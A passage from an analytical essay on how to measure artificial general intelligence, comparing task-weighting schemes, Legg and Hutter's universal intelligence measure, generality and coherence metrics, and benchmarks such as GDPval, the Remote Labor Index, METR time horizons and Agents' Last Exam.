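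One reply is that researchers should define AGI better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that some careful definitions already avoid some of these problems, and they can't rule out further improvement. But they say that people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also expect the words "intelligence" and "general" to attract hype however cautious researchers are.

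Physicists who hope for a single theory of nature still run thousands of separate experiments, so the argument that the goals conflict isn't very convincing. The worry about hype is stronger, as the claims Brockman and Huang made in September 2026 illustrate.

Specific goals can also be bad ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize researchers for pursuing one very specific goal, top scores on popular benchmarks. This is partly why they want users, people affected by the technology and experts from other fields to help choose what researchers work on.

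### Whether a general machine would be useful

A skeptic could go further and say that nobody needs a general machine. The world already has about eight billion people with general intelligence, and many of them would work for very little. Bronze Age smiths were presumably clever enough to make steel, but they lacked hot enough furnaces, and the mines and trade routes to supply them. If progress depends mostly on better tools, AI is one more tool, and we should judge it by the problems people can solve with it.

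This overlooks several ways a machine could differ from one more person. It could work faster or cost less. A firm has to recruit and train each new employee, but it can run as many copies of a trained model as it can buy hardware for. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinator could deal with all of them without layers of management. A machine no smarter than an average person could therefore have large effects. Some delays would remain, since even a brilliant medical researcher has to wait for clinical trial results.

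The reply shows that general machines could be valuable, but not that anyone needs a score for general intelligence. Testers can measure speed, cost and teamwork on particular tasks.

Skeptics also have a good argument against giving machines an IQ score. IQ roughly predicts people's other abilities, partly because nobody raises children solely to maximize it. AI developers do train systems to improve their scores, and once they optimize hard for a measure, it may stop tracking what it was meant to represent, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. A machine with an IQ of 500 might therefore still be unable to run a shop.

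Some indirect measures are useful despite Goodhart's law. A train's top speed is an imperfect guide to journey times, because passengers also have to wait and change, but faster trains have still shortened journeys. Goodhart's law also applies to lists of tasks, since developers can train for whatever is on the list, but it usually does less damage there. If a developer trains a system only to process invoices, its customers at least get their invoices processed, as long as the test invoices resemble their real ones.

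### Tasks that nobody has listed

Any fixed set of tasks may fail to capture general intelligence. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, calls the language models of that time "closed-scope". They could do many of the tasks that have examples on the internet, a range so wide that users might not notice its limits. Human intelligence is more open-ended. People now do and describe online many things that nobody knew how to do a century ago, and in another 50 years they will be doing things that nobody can list today.

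Supporters of task accumulation can add new tasks to their list as they appear, but the list will always lag behind, so it will be least informative about the newest tasks. Other tasks are easy to specify but slow to check. For example, a tester who asks for a novel that people will still read in 2100 would have to wait until then to mark the result.

The AI-generated proof on the Navier–Stokes problem makes Goertzel's description look dated, though it doesn't settle the argument. People have long proved theorems, and many examples are online, but this result went beyond anything people had achieved. A system can evidently go well past existing human knowledge without inventing a new kind of task.

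Some risks come from the range of tasks a machine can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, lists many fields in which AGI could automate mental work, including software development, legal analysis, finance, clinical diagnosis and marketing. It treats the effect on jobs and wages as uncertain, and asks whether demand for human labor can last.

Breadth matters because people who lose one kind of work often move to another. A bookkeeper replaced by a specialized program might retrain as a paralegal. If the same AI can do both jobs and improves at both with each release, retraining is much less likely to lead to secure work. Someone who looked at the results for each job separately could easily miss this.

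Misuse can also depend on combining abilities. A fraud might require research, programming and persuasive writing. A system that is mediocre at each but can carry out the whole fraud may be more dangerous than three excellent tools that a criminal has to operate separately.

Supporters could respond by testing longer combined tasks and counting how many occupations a single system covers, without setting a threshold for AGI. But they would have to stop claiming that nothing is lost by ignoring the system as a whole, because some of a regulator's decisions depend on the whole system.

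### Specialists against general-purpose models

We can judge machines by tasks without building a separate system for each one. Goldfeder and colleagues reject checklists of tasks, yet they think specialized systems will outperform general ones. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its developers designed and trained it specifically for this problem, and it greatly improved on earlier methods.

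Goldfeder and colleagues give several reasons to expect specialized systems to outperform general ones in other fields too. Training a system on many tasks can make it worse at some of them if the tasks compete for its capacity, an effect called negative transfer. Living things face similar trade-offs, and an organism suited to several environments is rarely ideal for any one of them. The researchers accept that methods which benefit from more computing power tend to beat methods with built-in expert knowledge. Developers may therefore need to know less about proteins in future, but they would still gain by building a system that only folds proteins. The researchers doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would beat a specialist at either.

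Recent results in mathematics, however, show that general-purpose models can excel at a difficult specialty. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems built for mathematics, together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini scored 35 and reached the gold standard. The comparison isn't clean, because the problems were different and Google had given Gemini extra preparation in mathematics. But in 2026 Astra, which OpenAI also sells for writing and office work, solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

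None of this shows that Astra could match AlphaFold on proteins. Mathematicians write down most of their knowledge in words and symbols, which suits a language model. Predicting a protein's shape depends on more specialized data. The advantage of specializing probably varies a lot between tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an exception that makes their claim hard to test. They say a general system might match a specialist if it specializes internally, for example by sending different queries to different parts of the model. If a general-purpose model wins, they can credit its internal specialists. A fairer test would give two systems the same design and computing budget, train one on a single task and the other on a hundred, and compare them on the task they share. AlphaFold and Astra differ in so many other ways that comparing them would reveal little about the effect of breadth.

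It makes no difference to customers whether the specialization is inside the model, because a general-purpose model can call on a specialist as a tool and give them the abilities of both. Cost may then matter more than the last few points of accuracy. A laboratory that needs a million protein structures has good reason to pay for a dedicated system, but a small firm with a hundred different office chores would probably rather use one general-purpose model than choose, connect and maintain a hundred specialists.

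## Choosing the tasks and adding up the scores

A firm that lists its office tasks still has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose it compares two AI systems on three tasks. System A handles 90% of customer emails correctly, 90% of invoices and 30% of price negotiations with suppliers. System B handles 70% of each. If the three tasks count equally, both systems average 70% and tie.

The tie disappears once the tasks have different weights. For a shop whose work is 50% emails, 40% invoices and 10% negotiation, A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, and B scores 0.70. For a purchasing agency whose work is 10% emails, 10% invoices and 80% negotiation, A scores 0.42 and B still scores 0.70. A is the better choice whenever negotiation makes up less than a third of the work.

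A plain average can hide weights like these. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. If a tester averages over all the questions, a gain of one percentage point in law counts almost six times as much as the same gain in chemistry. A model that gets 90% in law and 50% in chemistry scores 84% on the two subjects together, while a model with the opposite results scores 56%. If the tester averages the two subject scores instead, both models get 70%.

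### Generality as an average over tasks

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want evaluators to stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. They define the generality of a model M as its expected performance:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1. Q is the task distribution, which specifies the tasks that count and how much weight each one gets. The formula is a weighted average, so A's generality is 0.84 under the shop's distribution and 0.42 under the agency's.

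Dhar and colleagues contrast this with two assumptions they find behind many intelligence tests. "Stability" means that a fixed set of test tasks will stay representative. If the firm had tested only emails and invoices, A would have beaten B by 0.9 to 0.7, and nobody would have noticed that A negotiates badly. "Realism" means that all of a model's scores come from a hidden trait, which each task converts into a score in its own way. An average over tasks requires neither assumption.

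They illustrate the difference with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot on all three games, and it learns to play them all. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The last engineer tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the games make incompatible demands.

This example proves less than it seems to, because the successful engineer knew that polo would be on the test and so also worked from a fixed list, though a longer one. If the three games make incompatible demands, that engineer should have trouble too.

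The definition is sound, and testers can apply it without a theory of what happens inside the model. But it doesn't specify what Q should be. Dhar and colleagues ask for "a diverse and representative sample of tasks" but don't say what the sample should represent. The shop and the agency could both follow this advice and still disagree about which system is more general.

### Weighting tasks by simplicity

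Legg and Hutter specify the weights without referring to people. In their framework, an agent takes actions, and its environment responds with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

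They want to include as many environments as possible because they think flexibility is essential to intelligence. Garry Kasparov would still be a strong player if someone changed the rules of chess, they point out, whereas IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have been useless until people reworked it. They therefore include every environment whose behavior a computer could calculate, and define an agent's intelligence as

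Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V_μ(π)

The agent is π, and V_μ(π), which can't exceed 1, is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. This weighting keeps the sum finite even though there are infinitely many environments.

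Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can get closer and closer to the true value, but nobody can tell in general how close it has come. They therefore had to approximate the measure to make a practical test.

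The weights are also open to challenge. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects this justification. One can accept Occam's razor and still reject the weights. A doctor may be right to prefer the simplest diagnosis that fits the symptoms, but that doesn't make simple illnesses more important to treat. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

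A program's length also depends on the programming language or, in the formal theory, on the choice of reference machine. Suppose that in one language the email and invoice tasks each take 10 bits to describe and negotiation takes 13. Emails and invoices then each count eight times as much as negotiation, and A scores 0.86. In another language, emails and invoices might each take 13 bits and negotiation 10. The weights are then 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the same as the purchasing agency's, and A scores 0.42. Real tasks would need much longer programs, but only the differences in length affect the ranking, and here a difference of three bits can reverse it.

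*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of weights can make even AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score, follow an arbitrary policy, however silly. The weights strongly favor an environment that gives no further reward to an agent once it departs from that policy. An AIXI that plans with these weights will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

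With a suitable reference machine, any policy that a computer can follow will score close to the maximum, and AIXI can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped create, is "entirely subjective". Their reference machines are contrived, and a more natural one might give sensible results, but they know of no accepted way to decide which machine is natural. The measure avoids using people as the standard, but someone still has to choose the machine, and that choice affects the ranking.

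### Two mathematical problems

Dhar and colleagues support their definition with a theorem about testing on many tasks and a formula for how evenly a system performs, but both have serious errors.

The theorem is about testers who draw n tasks at random from Q and ask m questions on each. Luck on the questions adds an error of around 1/√m to their estimate of generality, and drawing unusually easy or hard tasks adds around 1/√n. Dhar and colleagues correctly add the two errors but then replace the sum with 1/√(nm), which doesn't follow. For 25 tasks with 10,000 questions each, and ignoring constants, the sum is 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, while the replacement is 0.002. The error from the choice of tasks shrinks only as testers add tasks, because more questions about invoices don't show how well a system negotiates.

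If emails, invoices and negotiation were a random sample from a much longer list of tasks, A's average of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.2, even if the testers had asked a million questions on each task. They would need about 300 tasks to reduce the error to 0.02.

The smaller bound would be about right if the tested tasks were the only ones that mattered, because choosing them would then add no error. But Dhar and colleagues reject such a fixed test set. Their advice to test on many tasks is still good, and the corrected calculation strengthens the case for it. However, the corrected calculation still assumes that the tasks are a random sample from Q, and a benchmark's designers may choose tasks because they are easy to write and grade.

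The formula deals with a weakness of averages. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Dhar and colleagues say that an evaluation must therefore depend on more than the average, which is odd because they defined generality as an average. They add a second measure, which they attribute to *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021).

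The 2021 paper separates how much a system can do from how evenly it does it. The researchers plot the system's success rate, ψ(h), against the difficulty of the tasks, h. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under the curve. A perfectly general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. "Spread", or S, measures how far a system departs from this pattern, and generality is 1/S. The two papers calculate S differently:

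- Hernández-Orallo and colleagues: S² = 2M − Ψ², where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh
- Dhar and colleagues: S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves

For a system that solves everything up to difficulty c and nothing harder, Ψ = c and M = c²/2. The original formula gives S² = c² − c² = 0. The newer formula gives S² = c³/12, which grows as the system improves. The table shows the results of both formulas for three imaginary systems.

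| System | Difficulties it solves | Capability | Original spread | Spread in Dhar and colleagues | Generality in Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| All-rounder | 0 to 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.13 | 0.11 |
| Specialist | 8 to 10 only | 2 | 5.66 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Under the newer formula, the beginner is about 11 times as general as the all-rounder, although the all-rounder can do everything the beginner can and much more. The specialist, which fails every easy task, ties with the beginner. The results are more sensible under the original formula, where the beginner and the all-rounder are both perfectly general and differ only in capability, and the specialist is much less general.

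Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found real examples of such specialists when they compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs could continue series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability because they could solve some difficult series. But they were less general than most of the people, because they failed on simple series that followed other patterns.

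This measure requires a scale of difficulty rather than weights for separate subjects. Suppose emails, invoices and negotiation are at three equally spaced levels, with negotiation the hardest. By the original formula, A's spread is 0.83 and B's is 1.37, so A is more general. If negotiation is the easiest instead, A's spread rises to 1.76 and B is more general.

Researchers can base the scale on features of the task, such as how many items someone must remember, or on how often others succeed at it. If those others are people, the scale again depends on a comparison with people. Two technical scales can also give different results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers by species, using two scales, and a different program was the most general on each.

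### Penalizing weak areas

An average also lets excellent results in one area make up for complete failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence because mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, so a severe weakness in memory can hold back the whole system.

Fourati replaces the plain average of n scores s₁ to sₙ with a family of averages:

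AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p = 1, AGI_p is the plain average. As p falls, low scores have more influence. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores) replaces it. At p = −1, AGI_p is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more influence. The coherence-based score is the average of AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. The table shows the results as percentages for the two office systems and for GPT-4 and GPT-5, using the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues.

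| Way of averaging | System A | System B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (p = 1) | 70 | 70 | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 66 | 70 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 62 | 70 | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 58 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 54 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence-based score | 62 | 70 | 7 | 24 |

B keeps its 70% throughout because its results are even. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (The plain average of 58% comes from an earlier version of the definition paper; the later version gives 57%.)

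The 24% depends heavily on how Fourati replaces zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. If the replacement were a hundredth of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 39%, and its coherence-based score from 24% to about 36%. Testers would need an enormous number of memory questions to distinguish a millionth of full marks from zero, so the choice of replacement has little to do with anything they can observe.

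Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of reasoning puzzles, where the strongest version scored about 18%. This is weak support because percentages on two tests of different difficulty aren't on a common scale, and easier puzzles would have seemed to support a higher figure.

Whether a score should penalize weak areas depends on how the work combines the tasks. Suppose every order at the purchasing agency requires an email, an invoice and a negotiation, and all three must succeed. If the outcomes are independent, A completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 24% of orders and B completes 34%. The geometric mean ranks the systems correctly here, because it is the cube root of these figures. If the three are separate jobs in equal numbers, A and B complete the same amount of work, and the plain average is correct. If a person does all the negotiating, the agency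 should choose A.

Fourati's argument therefore works better for mental faculties, which support one another, than for unrelated chores. Even for faculties, the result depends on how testers group the skills. GPT-5's score of 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% if testers use a weighted geometric mean within that category. Most of the drop comes from the model's zero for adaptation, which is worth only one of the category's ten points. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and that any score depends on which benchmarks go into it.

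### Whether the choice of tasks can be justified

Someone has to choose which tasks belong on the list, because no formula for combining scores can determine that. Anyone can make a new task by combining two old ones or changing the rules of a game, so the supply of tasks is endless and any list will leave out almost all of them. Someone also has to decide how much each task matters, and no experiment can show that negotiation deserves a weight of 80% rather than 10%. That decision is the same kind of value judgment that Johnson found in OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable".

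Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, states part of this objection mathematically. In this framework, anyone who calls a system AGI has to specify a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. The system must also meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning from earlier tasks, robustness to small changes and staying within safety constraints. Without these details, Majumdar argues, a claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false.

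One theorem is that the same system can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. The proof puts all the weight on a single task that the system does well, then on one that it does badly. A would pass if only emails counted and fail if only negotiation did. The proof is correct, but a distribution with one task is not a test of generality. The shop and the agency are better evidence for the same point, since both include all three tasks.

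Majumdar also says that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. The proof doesn't support this. It moves some weight to a task the system fails, and that weight must exceed the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, a system that never fails will still qualify unless more than 5% of the weight moves. A system already close to the limit could lose its status after a smaller change. The theorem is therefore a useful reason to leave a safety margin, but it doesn't show that a small change could overturn every claim to generality.

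The result about robustness has a similar gap. Majumdar shows that if a change to the tasks harms performance on any share of them, however small, the system can't be robust on all of them. But the definition of robustness allows some failures, so a system that gets worse on 1% of tasks still meets a standard that allows 5%. The proof works only if the tolerance is zero.

Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that no computer program can reliably certify that a system is AGI, and that an AI therefore can't certify itself. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that can inspect any other program's code and always decide correctly whether it has a given kind of behavior. But the theorem is about programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have limited time and memory. For a finite list of tasks, an evaluator can run the agent on each one until its time is up. Even where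 the theorem applies, it rules out only a perfect method for every possible program, so developers can still collect good evidence about one system by testing it on a large random sample of tasks.

The best reply to the objection is that most people don't need weights that suit everyone. The shop can count the emails, invoices and negotiations in last month's work and test both systems on a random sample. It can also give more weight to tasks where mistakes are expensive. These weights reflect the shop's priorities, which is appropriate because the shop is making the decision. Majumdar's framework supports this reply, since a claim about a stated distribution, scoring rule and budget is meaningful.

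Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation, because they weight prices by what households buy and no set of weights is right for every household. Fuel prices matter more to someone who drives a lot than the index suggests. The index is still useful because anyone can see what is in it and judge whether their own spending is similar. Testers can likewise publish the results for each task along with the total, so that the purchasing agency can replace the shop's weights with its own.

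Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead on that list. Disputes about weights affect the ranking only when each system is better than the other at something, as with A and B.

A declared distribution can go out of date. If the shop adopts A, its staff will probably learn to give it emails and keep the negotiations for themselves. A record of A's work would then overstate how well it does the shop's work as a whole, so the shop should keep sampling from all of its work, including what people still do.

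The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to call a system generally intelligent without naming a purpose. Majumdar correctly proves that the lowest average a system can get under any choice of weights is its score on its worst task, which is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. Since the list of possible tasks is endless, every real system and every person will fail completely at some of them.

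## Task-based measures in use and what they borrow from people

A shop can test an AI on tasks from its record of last month's work. Researchers who want to know what AI can do across an economy have no such record, so they usually ask workers for samples of what they do.

A model's score on a hard exam depends on how the examiners chose the questions. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, describe a set of 2,500 academic questions whose designers threw out any question that a leading model could already answer. They quote early scores of 8% or lower, which reflect the selection of questions as much as the models' ability. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, so the result is little help to a manager choosing a model for customer service.

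### Finished work compared with a professional's

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from 44 occupations. These are the largely digital occupations that earn the most in total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the professional made. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

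For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare unlabelled work from the model and the professional. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. A model as good as the professionals would score 50% without ties and more with them. The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%.

The experts could sometimes guess who had made what, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a few points' difference between two models may not mean much. The score also treats all losses alike, so a model that loses a comparison over ugly formatting is marked down as much as one that loses over made-up data, even though only the made-up data could cost a client money.

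Some of the losses were easy to prevent. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling the model to check its layouts, among other things, got rid of them and raised its win rate by five percentage points. The first scores therefore understated what the models could do with a better prompt.

GDPval would be a natural test of OpenAI's claims about Astra, because the company's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

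The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, but half took 11.5 hours or less.

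Trained evaluators and subject experts compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, perhaps because most of the AI work was clearly inadequate. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. That result is from October 2025, so it is weak evidence of what Astra could do.

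Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much a client would save across all the projects by always using the cheapest acceptable worker. Suppose one project costs $200 and another $10,000, and an AI can do only the first, for $10. The AI completes half the projects but cuts the total bill by less than 2%.

Dan Hendrycks is a senior author of both this index and *A Definition of AGI*. The two measures are compatible, because *A Definition of AGI* compares a machine with a single educated adult, while the index measures how much of a market's work a machine can do.

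### Task length in human hours

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to complete it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, picking out a type of file by its name, takes a few seconds. One of the harder ones, making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of the successful attempts. A computer scores the results.

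Each model attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into 0.5. The researchers choose the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the model has an even chance of success, so h is called its 50% time horizon. A larger β means the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer.

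In the first paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long, or about 22 minutes for o3. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so o3 should also succeed about 20% of the time on tasks that take people five times as long as its 50% horizon, or about nine hours.

The horizon measures task length by the time people take, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the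 rest.

Models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure well. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the first paper's doubling time of about seven months.

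Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so as models improve, the human times used for comparison are likely to depend more on guesswork.

### Past projects that a computer can mark

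*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses real projects but mostly does without human judges. It collects 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of computer-based work, with the help of more than 250 experts. The experts submitted past projects that had taken them days or weeks, each with a correct result and a way to check the AI's work against it.

Many checks begin with a condition that the work must meet to get any credit. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the cuts are. When a task depends on how something looks, an AI judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions about it. A system passes a task only if it gets full marks.

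In the first results, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness did best, passing 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed none of the 38 hardest, and no system passed more than one of them. OpenAI later reported 59.3% for Astra, according to the AGI Society, which doesn't specify whether this is the share of tasks passed or an average score that includes partial credit. The earlier leader's average score was about 42%, so Astra's gain would be about 35 percentage points in the first case and 17 in the second, either of which would be fast progress for about three months.

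The need for automatic checks limits which tasks can be included. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to rebuild an existing video game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. They would reject a request to design a new game with monsters, because a program can't check whether the game is any good.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR time horizon | Agents' Last Exam |
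|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' own work in 44 occupations | Freelancers' past projects | Software and research tasks, mostly designed for testing | Experts' past projects in 55 fields |
| Sample | 1,320 tasks, of which experts grade 220 | 240 projects | 170 tasks at first | 1,490 tasks, about a tenth of them public |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts | Automatic scoring | Mostly automatic scoring |
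| Standard | At least as good as the professional's work | A reasonable client would accept it | Score comparable to a successful person's | Full marks |
| First best result | 47.6% | 2.5% | About 110 minutes | 24.0% |
| Result for Astra | None reported by OpenAI | Not known | About a work week | 59.3% |

### Ten set tasks, or any task the judge likes

The ten tasks of Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage are much more varied. They include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of a new video game within hours, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three of the ten are writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery.

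A system has to do eight of the ten tasks, so it needs at least one of the prize-caliber achievements even if it does everything else. Very few people could pass, so passing is good evidence of great ability. But failing is weak evidence against generality, since most people with general intelligence would fail too. The rule also brings back a threshold, which task accumulation was supposed to avoid.

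The list has been public since before Astra's release, so developers can work toward it. Astra's formalization of the Navier–Stokes proof is a strong result on one of the ten tasks, though Marcus and Brundage ask for a system that can handle any proof in the literature.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026), a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, proposes the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge designs several days of work that a remote employee might do. Ng wants to keep the tasks secret until the test begins. The subject gets a computer with internet access and programs such as a web browser and Zoom. For instance, the judge might train the subject as a call-center operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

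Ng keeps the best feature of Turing's test, that the judge can ask for anything, which makes it hard for developers to prepare a model for the specific tasks it will face. Ng drops the requirement to deceive, which meant that a program in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's test, could gain an advantage by imitating human typing errors.

The Turing-AGI Test also covers learning on the job, which most of the other measures leave out. But one judge's choice of work can't establish that a machine is general, because a system could excel at call-center work and still be very bad at bookkeeping. To test generality, organizers would need many judges and a wide range of jobs, and each trial would take days. Ng doesn't specify how many trials a machine must pass or how often it may fail.

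### Removing the human reference

Task-based measures rely on people, although they are often presented as an alternative to comparing machines with people. Almost all the tasks come from human jobs, as in Nilsson's employment test. METR states a task's difficulty as the time a person needs to complete it, in hours. Experts supply the correct answers for Agents' Last Exam, and in GDPval experts set the standard and judge the results.

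However, comparing a model's spreadsheet with an accountant's doesn't require the model and the accountant to share a mental trait, so the objection to giving machines human tests is much weaker here.

Testers can remove some of the human elements. Automatic checks can replace judges, as they mostly do in Agents' Last Exam. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that GDPval could eventually compare new models with older, increasingly strong models instead of with professionals. Testers could then keep using the test after models overtake people, but a win rate of 60% would show only that the new model was better than the old one, not whether either could do the job.

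Human time is harder to replace as a measure of difficulty. Testers could instead use item-response theory to estimate difficulty from how often other models fail, and this would probably predict a new model's results better. But a score like "difficulty 2.3" means nothing to most people, who do understand "an hour's work". Human time also puts very different tasks on the same scale. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) praises the measure for this, but notes that some simple spatial tasks are quick for people and hard for AI, while other tasks take people an extremely long time and AI very little.

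*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed METR's public data on 228 tasks. It found that, within METR's own field, the time a task takes people is a reasonably good guide to how hard it is for AI overall, although the relationship has a noticeable kink between two and 30 minutes.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that benchmarks should not choose tasks by share of GDP or from a list of occupations. They expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few fields, so they test chip design, cybersecurity, biology and eight other fields, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. The benchmark is not meant to represent the human workforce, but its fields are still ones that people work in.

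A tester could measure a system without any human reference by asking it to cut a factory's energy use, speed up a computer program or find a material that conducts better than any known one. The tester would record kilowatt-hours, running time or conductivity, and could state the difficulty of further progress in money or computing power. Such a measure would be very useful to the factory's owner, who doesn't care whether any engineer could have matched the result. It could also track progress beyond human level.

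A measure with no human reference wouldn't help much with the questions that make people interested in AGI. A bookkeeper who wants to know whether to retrain needs a comparison between AI and bookkeepers. People would also still have to choose what it measures. For most purposes, it makes sense to keep the human reference and state exactly what it is.

### Why tasks don't add up to projects

The first results from GDPval and the Remote Labor Index were published at about the same time. Both require work at least as good as a professional's, yet the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

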